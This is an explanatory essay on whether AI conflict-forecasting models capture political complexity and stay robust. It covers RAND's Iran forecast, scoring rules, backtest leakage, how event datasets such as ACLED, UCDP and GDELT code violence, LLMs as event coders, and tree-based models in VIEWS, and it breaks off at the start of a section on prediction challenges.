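# Can AI models capture social and political complexity and stay reliable when conditions change?

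## What the question asks and how an answer can be tested

Conflict forecasting tries to estimate where violence, unrest or a change of regime is likely. Governments, aid agencies, insurers and armies use AI models for it, and armies also use AI to support military decisions directly. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* reports that two decades of attempts to build such models gave disappointing results, but that recent advances in machine learning have persuaded many data scientists to try again. People who work with the models disagree about how far to trust them, partly because politics may be too complex for a model to capture, and partly because a model built on the past has to work in a future that may not resemble it.

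### A 20% chance of collapse in Iran

In May 2026, during a truce between the United States and Iran, The Economist asked the American think-tank RAND to try its new AI forecasting system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF), on Iran. ISF estimated a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or give way to another before 2027. Many experts would have given a lower figure. RAND ran the system without classified intelligence and without the human vetting of inputs and outputs that is usual when a government agency commissions a forecast.

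RAND describes integrated strategic forecasting (ISF) as a hybrid of probability forecasting and older foresight techniques such as scenario writing. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, sets out the procedure, which was designed for human teams. Analysts write scenarios, break each one into drivers and observable signals, and turn the signals into narrow questions with definite answers. Forecasters put probabilities on those questions, and the analysts feed the probabilities back into the scenarios.

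Agreement with other forecasts gives only limited reason to trust the 20% figure. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, put the chance of the regime falling before 2027 at 19% on 4 May, according to Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?*. But an AI system that searches the public web can find a market price and repeat it. The price was also unstable. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated as Markets Bet Against His Iran War* gives it as 51% on 28 February, the day American strikes began. In March, *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) reported that American intelligence thought regime change unlikely in either a short or a long war, which is consistent with a 20% chance.

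### Representation and robustness

We could trust the number because of either of two properties of the model that produced it. Representation is whether the model captures the features of the situation that determine the outcome. Robustness is whether it stays accurate when conditions change.

Iran shows how much a model would have to represent. With no cohesive armed opposition and no ground invasion planned, regime change would depend on large-scale defections from the security forces, according to ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence worldwide. NESA Center's *Iran After a Powerful Supreme Leader* (2026) emphasizes coordination within a small elite, in which the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) holds effective power. An officer who is thinking of defecting has to guess whether other officers will, while they make the same guess about him. So the outcome depends on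 what the actors expect of each other, which counts of troops or protests don't measure.

Causes also interact, and the same cause can have different effects in different places. GZERO Media's *How is Iran's regime still in power?* describes a government that is considering bread rationing and that fears a rural revolt more than one in Tehran, because it recruits young men from rural communities into the Basij, the militia it uses against protesters. A bread shortage in those villages could therefore create protesters and also weaken the force used to stop them, while in a rich district of the capital it would only create protesters. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme (UNDP), told The Economist that growing inequality might be less likely to cause unrest than a change in how people perceive it. A model that measures only income inequality would miss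 that change. Scognamillo also warned that a forecast of unrest can tempt a regime to crack down early, so the forecast can affect the events it is meant to predict.

A model can score well on accuracy while representing almost none of this social and political complexity. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a model whose only input is the pattern of past violence in space and time. The paper mainly compares it with VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System led from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which also uses economic indicators and political institutions. HydraNet scored higher than the 2020 version of VIEWS on the main measure for all three types of violence, in a comparison that left out the Middle East. An even simpler method is the persistence baseline, which forecasts that the near future will resemble the recent past and uses no political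 information. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that a baseline of this sort beat most of the entries in an earlier VIEWS competition on common measures. Such a baseline works where conditions stay the same, but by construction it can never predict an onset, the start of organised violence in a place that had been at peace.

This kind of accuracy can also disappear quickly. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), which extracts trends from past conflict, performed fairly well from January to March 2015 but drastically worse in April, partly because fighting in northeastern Nigeria fell and the model predicted violence that did not occur.

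A model can also capture a political system accurately and then become outdated when the system changes. In early 2025, a model might have perfectly described how Iran's clerics kept power. The NESA Center judged that the IRGC, rather than the clerics, dominated the system after the twelve-day war that June, so the model's description would have been out of date. This is an example of what statisticians call a distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions that produced a model's training data and those in which people use it. Distribution shifts come in several types.

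### Four kinds of model

Statistical conflict models learn from event data, in which each reported protest, battle or attack is one row listing its date, place, actors, type and death count. One such model, ACLED's CAST, correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará would see two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023.

An LLM forecaster runs on one or more large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can read, reason and write about questions they weren't specifically trained for. It searches for information on a question, such as the Iranian one, and returns a probability.

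Researchers also use LLMs to simulate people. They instruct the model to answer as a given voter or head of government would, and treat its answers as a stand-in for what the real person would say or do.

Military decision-support systems inform or recommend a decision that a human still makes. Some have a narrow task, such as finding vehicles in drone footage. Whether a shape in the footage is a truck does not depend on what anyone believes about it, and someone can often check the answer the same day.

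### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if Iran's regime lasts the year and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it falls. Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If the true probability is 20%, a forecaster who states 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, compared with about 0.18 for stating 5% and about 0.26 for stating 51%.

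Brier scores can hide skill at predicting rare events, which matters a great deal for conflict forecasting because onsets of war are rare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a base rate of 5%, meaning that such events occur in 5% of comparable cases. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events, and none about the coin flips, averages about 0.125. Another forecaster, who cannot tell which rare events will happen but does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips, averages about 0.10 and looks superior, since lower scores are better.

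Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives a 30% chance of at least 100 deaths in each of ten cases, and three of the ten reach 100 deaths, it is well calibrated on those cases. Good calibration is necessary, but it is fairly easy to achieve without being informative. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone identify the likely winner. A forecaster who gives five front-runners 10% each, including the eventual pope, and the rest about 0.5% each is much more useful but worse calibrated, because one of the five cardinals given 10% won, a rate of 20%. The Brier score, on which lower is better, correctly favors the more useful forecast, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

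For yes-or-no warnings, researchers count hits and misses. Suppose a model covers 1,000 districts, violence breaks out in 10 of them, and the model flags 20 districts, 6 of them correctly. Precision is the share of warnings that were right, 6 of 20 or 30%. Recall is the share of outbreaks that drew a warning, 6 of 10 or 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.40, and it falls towards zero if either one does. Accuracy would be useless here because a model that never warned of anything would be right in 99% of the districts. That figure is realistic, since the VIEWS data divide Africa and the Middle East into cells about 55 kilometres across, and as many as 99% of the monthly observations record no deaths. Precision and recall depend on the threshold the modeller sets for a warning, so HydraNet's comparison with VIEWS used average precision, which summarises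 precision over all possible thresholds.

Some models forecast a whole distribution, with a probability for every possible number of deaths. The measure for those is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x or fewer deaths, and y is the number that occurred. The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 for values of x below y and 1 from y upwards. The integral adds up the squared gap between the forecast curve and this step at the true value, and a lower score is again better. If the forecast is a single number, the score equals the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

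Hegre and colleagues give two forecasts that show how a mean can hide a serious risk. One puts 99% on no deaths and 1% on 120 deaths. The other puts 40% on no deaths and 60% on one death. Both means are small, 1.2 deaths for the first and 0.6 for the second, but only the first forecast should worry a relief agency. Lower scores are better. If nobody dies, the first forecast scores 0.01² × 120 = 0.012 and the second 0.6² × 1 = 0.36. If 120 people die, they score about 117.6 and 119.2. The first forecast does only slightly better in that case, although it alone allowed for a massacre, because it gave that outcome a probability of just 1%.

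### Why one forecast proves so little

According to GZERO Media, the supreme leader Mojtaba Khamenei and the IRGC remained in control of Iran in early December 2026. RAND's system gave an 80% chance that they would last the year, and a sceptic gave 95%. If they do last, the result will favour the sceptic by 95 to 80, which is only very weak evidence. A collapse would have favoured RAND by four to one, since its system gave that outcome 20% and the sceptic gave it 5%, but the sceptic could still have replied that one-in-twenty events do happen. *The Currents of Conflict* makes the same point about maps of violence, where a district that stays quiet may still have been in real danger.

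Only a long record can show whether 20% or 5% is the more accurate forecast. Over 40 comparable forecasts, 20% implies about eight collapses and 5% implies about two. But the forecasts need to be reasonably independent, and the answers to political questions are often correlated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 American election, which settled many questions about 2025 at once. A forecaster who had assumed the right winner could rank first through luck and overconfidence.

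Anyone scoring a forecast of "collapse or replacement" also has to decide beforehand what sort of replacement the wording covers. On 28 February, for example, traders on Polymarket put a 28% chance on the removal of Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, by the end of March. Within days he was dead and his son had succeeded him, but the regime stayed in place.

### Backtests and true-future tests

Long records take years to build, so researchers use backtests as a shortcut. They give a model only the information available at some past date, ask about events since then, and score the answers at once. In a true-future test, they fix the forecasts before the events happen, so knowledge of the outcome can't leak in. The VIEWS challenge included both. Its 13 teams had to submit final forecasts by 23 June 2024 for the twelve months from July 2024, using data up to April, and they also produced backtests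 for 2018 to 2023.

Backtests are the weaker evidence because information about later events can leak into them in many ways. Sometimes the answer can be inferred from the question. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a tester in 2025 who asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. If the tester already has the answer, it must be no, because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. They found that at least 10% of the questions in one published forecasting set were trivial for this sort of reason. Search engines can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles on American electoral politics, an association that the Capitol riot of 2021 created. In statistical models the leak is less obvious. A model trained on data up to 2019 contains no data from 2020, but the people choosing its variables in 2024 know which wars have broken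 out since.

The main worry with LLMs is that the training text already reported the outcome, and even a small leak can improve the score a lot. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the true outcome. The remaining error is then (1 − w) of what it was, and the Brier score is (1 − w)² of what it would have been without the leak. Suppose a model without leaked information would give a 20% chance to an event that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.64. A leak that covers half the distance moves the forecast to 60% and the score to 0.16, which is three quarters of the improvement a complete leak would produce. The improvement is largest for outcomes that surprised people and that the training text covered heavily, as is often the case when a government falls.

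There is also no easy way to check for leakage. Auditors usually compare a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, and suspect a leak if the earlier scores are better. Zhang and Stadie made this comparison for five leading models using only questions settled after each model's cutoff, and four of the five still appeared to have leakage. Models legitimately have more information about the period near their cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate that advantage from leakage or from skill. They still support backtests if the tester has an outside reference, such as a second model known to be free of leakage. When they applied their own methods, five models with suspicious score gaps showed no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested.

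True-future tests are slow. They also cover few wars in a single year, and scores vary widely from year to year, which is why the VIEWS organisers wanted the backtests too. A calm year is a weak test of robustness because conditions barely change.

### The optimists and the sceptics

Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology, calls ISF "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted. The optimists' case does not require perfect forecasts. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* notes that new forecasting methods have outperformed highly trained intelligence analysts, and argues that small gains in accuracy could matter a lot where single decisions have massive consequences. LLM forecasters have since matched superforecasters, people with a record of being among the most accurate in large forecasting tournaments. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025)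 treats the features that models lack as largely a data problem. It argues that better data in the intelligence agencies will do more than further AI research to overcome many of the technical obstacles to simulating all the risk factors together.

Sceptics doubt that the decisive data exist. Scognamillo's team at the UNDP finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only where conflict is already under way. He says all models appear unreliable for predicting its onset, because the available data often miss what triggers a crisis. Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, says disinformation campaigns are making social media less useful for prediction. Part of any outcome is also irreducibly uncertain, meaning that no model could predict it from what can be known beforehand. If a regime's survival depends on whether a few commanders lose their nerve one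 night, a better database of protests would not reveal what they will do, and the commanders may not know beforehand either.

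## How political situations become data, and what is left out

The easiest way to judge the sceptics' complaint about missing data is to follow one event, here an invented riot, into a dataset. On a Friday, traders in a Nigerian market town gather to protest against higher stall fees. Some throw stones at the police and burn the district tax office, and the police open fire. A local radio station reports that several people died. The next day a national newspaper repeats the story and quotes a police spokesman who says two people died.

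### One riot, one row

A researcher at ACLED who finds these stories starts by choosing an event type. ACLED has six types, divided into 25 sub-types. It treats violent or destructive acts by a crowd of three or more people as a riot. The traders had gathered to demonstrate, so the sub-type is "violent demonstration" rather than "mob violence". The researcher records the first actor as "Rioters (Nigeria)", the label for every rioting crowd in the country, and the second as the police. The order doesn't indicate who started the violence. If a traders' association took part, its name goes in a separate column.

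To map the riot, the researcher enters the coordinates of the town's centre. If the stories had named only a region, the researcher might have used the provincial capital's coordinates and added a code marking the location as imprecise. Anyone who ignored that code would wrongly conclude that the riot happened in the capital.

The death count depends heavily on wording. When sources disagree, ACLED takes the lowest figure, which here is two. If only the radio station had covered the riot, "several" would have become either 3 or 10, depending on the scale of the event. "Dozens" becomes 12. "Casualties" becomes zero, because the word can mean injuries alone. A report that doesn't mention deaths is also coded as zero, so users can't tell a riot in which nobody died from one whose deaths went unreported. ACLED warns that death counts are usually the most biased and least accurate part of conflict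 reporting.

### What the row leaves out

The row contains almost nothing about why the traders turned violent. Suppose a rumour had gone round that morning that the council had spent the town's flood relief money on cars. The rumour would then explain why a crowd that had gathered over stall fees rioted, and another town with higher fees but no rumour might stay calm. The target may also have been symbolic. If the army used the tax office as a prison under military rule, burning it challenged the state in a way that burning a warehouse would not have.

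For forecasting, the most serious omission is probably what people expected to happen. The traders may have assumed that the police would not shoot, since many of the officers were their neighbours. Now that two people are dead, the traders may stay at home next time or come back armed, and the police commander has to guess which. Two towns could therefore have identical rows in the data even if traders later stay at home in one and come back armed in the other.

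ACLED's rows include a short note in plain language, which might mention the fees or even the rumour. But a model that only counts events by type and place does not use this note.

Some of this loss is deliberate. To compare a riot in Nigeria with one in Peru, researchers have to ignore much of what is peculiar to each. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project, aims to make conflicts comparable across the world rather than to give the most complete picture of any one conflict, according to its *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026).

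### ACLED, UCDP and GDELT

UCDP would probably leave the riot out of its main dataset. Its definition of an event requires an organised actor and at least one death, and a crowd of angry traders is not organised in UCDP's sense. The police are, but the shooting would count only if it belonged to a conflict or a campaign against civilians that had caused at least 25 deaths in some year. Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson (2022), in *Violent Political Protest*, introduced a separate UCDP category for unorganised civilians who challenge a state, but that also has a threshold of 25 casualties a year. ACLED has no minimum number of deaths. The difference affects many events. ACLED's *Raleigh Report* (2026) covers over a million protests and riots from about six years, of which 11.3%, or more than 110,000, were riots.

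Both projects use human coders. ACLED's researchers read thousands of sources in over 75 languages, including reports from local partner organisations, and publish every week. UCDP's coders are all full-time, long-term employees, and many have followed the same countries for years. Each month they first search news databases for words such as "kill", "wounded" and "massacre", then turn to local media, aid groups and specialists for unclear cases. They record low, best and high estimates of deaths for each event, while ACLED gives a single number.

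GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, has no human coders. Software scans online news, matches phrases to a list of over 300 kinds of event, and publishes the results every 15 minutes. This is fast and cheap, but nobody removes the mistakes. GDELT checks for repeated mentions of an event only during the first 15 minutes, so it could record the newspaper's version of our riot as a second riot. It once recorded an article about India's protected cows as a use of conventional military force. In 2014 the website FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to report a steep rise in kidnappings in Nigeria, and then had to apologise. Much of the rise was repeated coverage of a single crime, the abduction of the Chibok schoolgirls. The analysis had also found an unusual number of kidnappings around the capital, because GDELT puts events with no known location at the centre of the country.

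ACLED and UCDP disagree about whether definitions should change as the forms of violence change. ACLED researchers have argued that UCDP's fixed criteria obscure militias and gangs. Öberg (2025), UCDP's director, replies in *Measurement Sophistry* that nobody can measure a trend with definitions that keep changing. He also objects to their main example, Mexico in 2021, where they had counted 6,739 civilian deaths in ACLED's data and only 28 in UCDP's. UCDP had recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year, more than twice ACLED's total, but its coders marked most of the dead as unknown because they could seldom tell whether they were civilians or gang members. Öberg is defending his own dataset, but he is right that a narrower definition does not always give a lower count.

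Two careful projects ought at least to agree on the rough size of a large war, but they do not always manage it.

### Two counts of the war in Ethiopia

In 2022 the Ethiopian government was fighting the Tigray People's Liberation Front in northern Ethiopia. ACCORD's *Ethiopia, Year 2022* (2023), which summarizes ACLED's data as of March 2023, gives 6,797 deaths from all political violence in Ethiopia that year, 699 of them in Tigray. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace institute, UCDP first counted over 100,000 battle-related deaths in the Tigray war alone. By the time Öberg wrote, UCDP's figure was over 162,000, about 24 times ACLED's early total for the whole country.

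The two datasets also differ on where the violence was worst. In ACLED's data, the deadliest region was Oromia, with 4,538 deaths, more than six times as many as Tigray. A model trained on that data would have learned that the main danger was in Oromia rather than Tigray.

The coding rules probably explain part of the gap. ACLED leaves out events that it can't date to within about a month, and it generally won't enter a death toll for a whole country until researchers can divide it into specific events. UCDP accepts events dated only to within a year and located only by country. When reporters can't reach a war and only summary estimates are available, ACLED's rules tend to produce a count that is far too low, while UCDP's tend to produce one that is closer to the true toll but vague about where and when people died.

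### Unreported, late and false information

Sudan shows how much can go unreported. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that violence killed over 26,000 people in Khartoum state in the first 14 months of the civil war that began in 2023. ACLED acknowledges that this is more than its own count for the whole country over the same period. It says its figures are lower than other estimates mainly because it excludes indirect deaths, such as those from hunger, but that can't explain this gap because the 26,000 are violent deaths. The same researchers found that 90% of deaths in the state went unrecorded, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency.

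Events without deaths are even easier to miss. In a comparison Öberg cites, none of the troop movements that the peacekeeping mission in Darfur logged matched a troop movement in ACLED's data. This matters most for predicting the onset of war, because there are few deaths to count beforehand and the warning signs are events such as troop movements, threats and small protests.

Press coverage also varies widely in quality and quantity between places and periods, Högbladh notes, because news agencies move their offices and change their priorities. If an agency opens a bureau in a neglected province, recorded violence there may rise while actual violence stays the same. Local media fill some of the gaps by reporting smaller events, but Öberg warns that they are more likely to favour one side.

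Estimates of a death toll can also rise months after the event. In late October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary group, captured the city of El Fasher and massacred civilians. Adnkronos' *Sudan, October sees sad record of civilian casualties, over 1,500 dead* (2025), published in early November, reports that ACLED counted just over 3,000 deaths in all of Sudan that month, slightly fewer than the 3,240 in October 2024. In February 2026 the UN put the toll in El Fasher at 6,000 or more in three days, and OPB's *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026) adds that investigators thought the true number was much higher. *Sudan's civil war* (Schlindwein, 2026) reports that by April experts were estimating around 70,000.

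A model that tracked only total deaths would thus have received data in November 2025 that made October look like an ordinary month. ACLED's count of civilian deaths was unusually high, at 1,545 compared with 966 a year earlier, but it was far below later estimates for El Fasher alone. A backtest run today could give the model corrected October figures that weren't available at the time, unless researchers have saved each version of the data as it came out. Such revisions are routine. UCDP publishes provisional events every month, then drops some and adds others before the annual release.

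Disinformation is harder to correct because people design it to look like evidence. Armed groups exaggerate the enemy's losses and hide their own crimes, and social media let them do so directly. ACLED does not collect social media posts in bulk, and uses only accounts that its researchers know or have verified. Ignoring social media altogether would mean losing evidence. RSF fighters posted videos of their own brutality in El Fasher on Telegram, and the UN found that its witnesses' testimony agreed with video footage and satellite images.

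### Language models as coders

LLMs could read far more reports than any human team and, unlike GDELT's software, can usually distinguish a cow from an army, but they might add errors of their own. To test this, Muki and Owolabi's *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) compared six models on 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. Each model read an event's description and chose one of ACLED's six event types. Four were small general-purpose models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Muki and Owolabi had trained the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, further on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

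The general models matched ACLED's event type for 65% to 79% of the Nigerian events and 62% to 70% of the Cameroonian ones. Gemma labelled 62 of 339 Cameroonian battles, or 18%, as violence against civilians, but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. Llama mislabelled 10% of the battles in the same way. An aid agency using such a model would mistake many fights between armed groups for attacks on civilians.

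Loaded language also changed the labels. Adding "unprovoked" to Nigerian reports changed the label in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for neutral edits. Adding "violating human rights" changed it in 67%, but that figure comes from only six cases and deserves little weight. When Llama changed a label, it nearly always gave a new reason, but it mentioned the added words only 18% of the time. Reports of the same killing from an army spokesman and a human rights group could therefore get different labels, and the model's explanation would seldom mention the wording that caused the difference.

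Training on conflict data removed most of these problems. The two adapted models agreed with ACLED on about 97% of Nigerian events and 94% to 96% of Cameroonian ones. They mislabelled fewer than 1% of Cameroonian battles as attacks on civilians, and loaded wording had little effect on their labels.

Muki and Owolabi conclude that a bias in favour of governments remained. In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA applied the label "violence against civilians" 31.7 percentage points less often to events involving state forces than to events involving other groups. But most of that gap must already be in ACLED's labels. The model disagreed with ACLED on only 30 of the 1,000 events, and each group had 500 events, so its errors could account for at most 6 points of the gap. The remaining 26 points or so could reflect a real difference, if soldiers mostly fight battles while other groups more often attack villagers.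 They could also reflect bias in the sources, if journalists report the army's version. Testing the model against ACLED's labels can't distinguish between these explanations. The share of attacks on civilians that the model missed is a better measure of its own bias. That share was 6.6 points higher when state forces were involved, compared with 22.5 points higher for Mistral.

These were small models, and the best current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but larger models' answers about a war still vary with the language of the question. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT, Claude and Gemini models rate statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by 70 points in Ukrainian and only 45 in Russian, on a scale that runs to 100. Chupilkin suggests that propaganda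 in the training text may be one cause of the difference, but did not trace it. If it is, disinformation could affect the model that codes the reports as well as the reports themselves.

### Would richer data solve the problem?

Fixing the coding errors and also measuring motives, rumours and expectations might help, and the best evidence on how much comes from sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their households would be doing when the children were 15. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between birth and age nine, and could see the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back.

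Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They scored predictions with a version of R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. A simple benchmark with four variables did almost as well. Three of the variables described the mother, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine, which makes the benchmark similar to the persistence baseline in conflict forecasting.

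Poor predictions can have three sources, and they call for different remedies. Let Y be the outcome, X the variables in the dataset, Z everything that anyone could have known beforehand (including X), and f(X) the model's forecast. On new cases, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|Z])²] + E[(E[Y|Z] − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

The first term is irreducible uncertainty, and the second is the added error from missing variables. The third is learning error, which is how much worse the model predicts than the best possible model using the same variables. Learning error is often large when there are too few cases to learn from.

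Suppose that half of the market towns with higher stall fees also have an angry rumour, and that riots break out in 50% of the towns with a rumour and 10% of those without. With data on rumours, the best possible forecasts would have an average Brier score of 0.17, all of it irreducible. Without those data, the best forecast is 30% for every town, and the score rises to 0.21. If a model without those data had only ten past cases to learn from, and five happened to be riots, it would forecast 50% everywhere and score 0.25. Collecting data on rumours would remove at most 0.04 of that error, and more cases would remove another 0.04.

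New variables can also make learning harder. The Fragile Families data had about six variables for every family whose outcome the teams could see, so a model could easily find patterns that were only coincidences. Conflict researchers have data on many district-months, but conflict began in few of them, and adding new measures of public mood would not increase that number.

To find out what the models had missed, some of the same researchers interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024). Some of what had mattered in these families' lives happened after the last survey available to the models. Other things had happened earlier, but the surveys had not asked about them or had measured them badly. The researchers concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even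 with large datasets and complex algorithms. Interviews can't show how large each source of error was, though. It is easy to explain a child's grades once you know them, and a factor that seems decisive in one family may have made no difference in many others.

Someone who builds conflict models could reply that how well we can predict a child's grades is a poor guide to how well we can predict wars. Violence in a district is the sum of many people's actions, and sums are often easier to predict than their parts. If 1,000 villages each have a 5% chance of being attacked this month, and the attacks are independent, the expected number of villages attacked is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. A forecast of 50 will usually be close, even if nobody can predict which villages will be attacked.

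The reply is good when the parts are independent, but violence spreads. Many villages may face the same militia or hear the same rumour. With a correlation of 0.1 between villages, the standard deviation of the number of attacks rises from 7 to about 69, which is more than the expected number. Even worldwide totals can depend on one place. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) estimates that one-sided violence, meaning deliberate attacks on civilians, killed around 76,500 people in 2025, over 400% more than the year before, mainly because of attacks in El Fasher.

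## What statistical conflict models learn from the past

Researchers have to add up the events in event data before a statistical model can learn from them. VIEWS counts the deaths each month in every country and in each of its grid cells in Africa and the Middle East. Researchers then train models to find patterns that connect those deaths with earlier measurements from the same place.

### From death counts to a forecast

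VIEWS has about 100 variables for each country and each cell. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* sorts the usual variables into conflict history, protest, geography and national conditions. Conflict history includes deaths in recent months and the time since the last death. Geography includes the distance to the capital or nearest border, and national conditions include regime type and the size of the economy. VIEWS trains several models on such data and combines their forecasts into one, called an ensemble, because some of their individual errors cancel out. Its forecasts run up to 36 months ahead. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests a rival model against them, argues that even 12 months is probably too far ahead to predict the ups and downs of a conflict reliably.

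Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, describe a forecasting system that uses VIEWS's data for 13,110 grid cells. They train a separate model for each number of months ahead. Suppose it is the end of October 2017 and they want a forecast for December 2018, 14 months away. They train the 14-month model on what each cell looked like in past months and how many people died there 14 months later. The last month they can use is August 2016, because its outcome arrived in October 2017 and the outcomes for later months are not yet known.

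The forecast has two stages. A classifier estimates the probability that anyone will die in the cell that month. A second model, trained only on cell-months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if violence occurred. The stages are separate because the conditions that start violence may differ from those that make it deadly. The final forecast combines them in a list of 1,000 possible outcomes. If the classifier gives a 3% chance of violence, 30 of the outcomes come from the second model and the other 970 are zeros. If ten of those 30 exceed 25 deaths, the forecast gives a 1% chance of more than 25 deaths.

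The forecasts for 2018 contained both kinds of mistake. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the outcomes in the forecast were zero deaths, but a significant number of people died there. The system also forecast a raised risk for other cells near active fighting, where no violence followed. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their system predicted the location of violence better than its timing. The forecast for a cell changed little from month to month, while actual deaths came in spikes.

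Neural networks can do the same job without a list of variables. HydraNet, the network in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, treats each month as a picture in which every pixel is a grid cell and the three colour channels are three types of violence. It learns small filters that pick out local patterns, such as a cluster of violence spreading outwards, and carries a memory of each cell from month to month. For violence involving a state, its average precision was 0.304, compared with 0.272 for the older VIEWS ensemble and 0.13 for a forecast of no change. But VIEWS did slightly better on another common measure, how often a model ranks a violent cell above a peaceful one.

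### How a decision tree handles context

The main argument that these models capture social and political complexity is that decision trees, from which Mittermaier and colleagues built both stages, can represent interactions that a simple formula misses. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) note in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* that political scientists were calling conflict "highly nonlinear, massively interactive, and heavily context dependent or contingent" as early as 2000.

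Take the Iranian bread shortage, with invented numbers. Suppose that serious unrest normally breaks out in 2% of district-months, and that a shortage makes no difference except in the rural districts where the regime recruits its militia. There it raises the figure to 12%. A linear formula has the form

P = a + b × shortage + c × recruiting district

where shortage and recruiting district are each 1 or 0. The formula has to add the same amount, b, for a shortage everywhere. If all four combinations are equally common, the best fit gives 9.5% for recruiting districts with a shortage and 4.5% for the two combinations with only one of the conditions. For districts with neither, it gives −0.5%, which is impossible. Logistic regression, the standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, avoids negative probabilities, but a shortage still has to multiply the odds by the same factor everywhere.

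A decision tree sorts cases using a series of questions, such as whether there is a bread shortage and, if so, whether the regime recruits in that area. Each answer leads either to another question or to a final group of past cases, and the forecast is the frequency of unrest in that group. Two questions are enough to reproduce the 2% and the 12% exactly.

A researcher could fix the formula by adding a term that multiplies shortage by recruiting district. But the researcher would have to think of that combination first, and 100 variables make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. An algorithm that builds trees tries many questions and keeps the ones that best separate violent cases from peaceful ones. A single tree can easily pick up coincidences, so modellers use hundreds. A random forest builds each tree from a different random sample of the cases, selects questions from random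 subsets of the variables, and averages the trees' results. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

This flexibility seems to help with real data. Mittermaier and colleagues also tried logistic regression for the first stage, and it performed two to three times worse than the trees.

Trying to make the system more sensitive to context gave a less encouraging result. Because conflict may work differently in different places, they divided Africa and the Middle East into six regions with different patterns of violence and trained separate models for each. These did slightly worse than the single model for the whole area. The single model may already have learned the regional differences, but there may also have been too few cases to learn them from. Of the roughly 4.4 million cell-months in the training data, fewer than 0.4% (at most about 17,500) had any deaths,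 and many of those came from the same few wars. Each question in a decision tree divides these cases into smaller groups, so after a few questions a group may contain little more than one war.

Nor will any number of trees find an interaction with something that nobody measured, such as whether militiamen expect their commanders to pay them.

### Conflictology and the prediction challenges

The 2023/24 VIEWS challenge tested how useful these methods are. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models, ranging from simple summaries of past deaths to transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. In the true-future test, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, the models had to predict how many deaths UCDP would record in conflicts involving a state.

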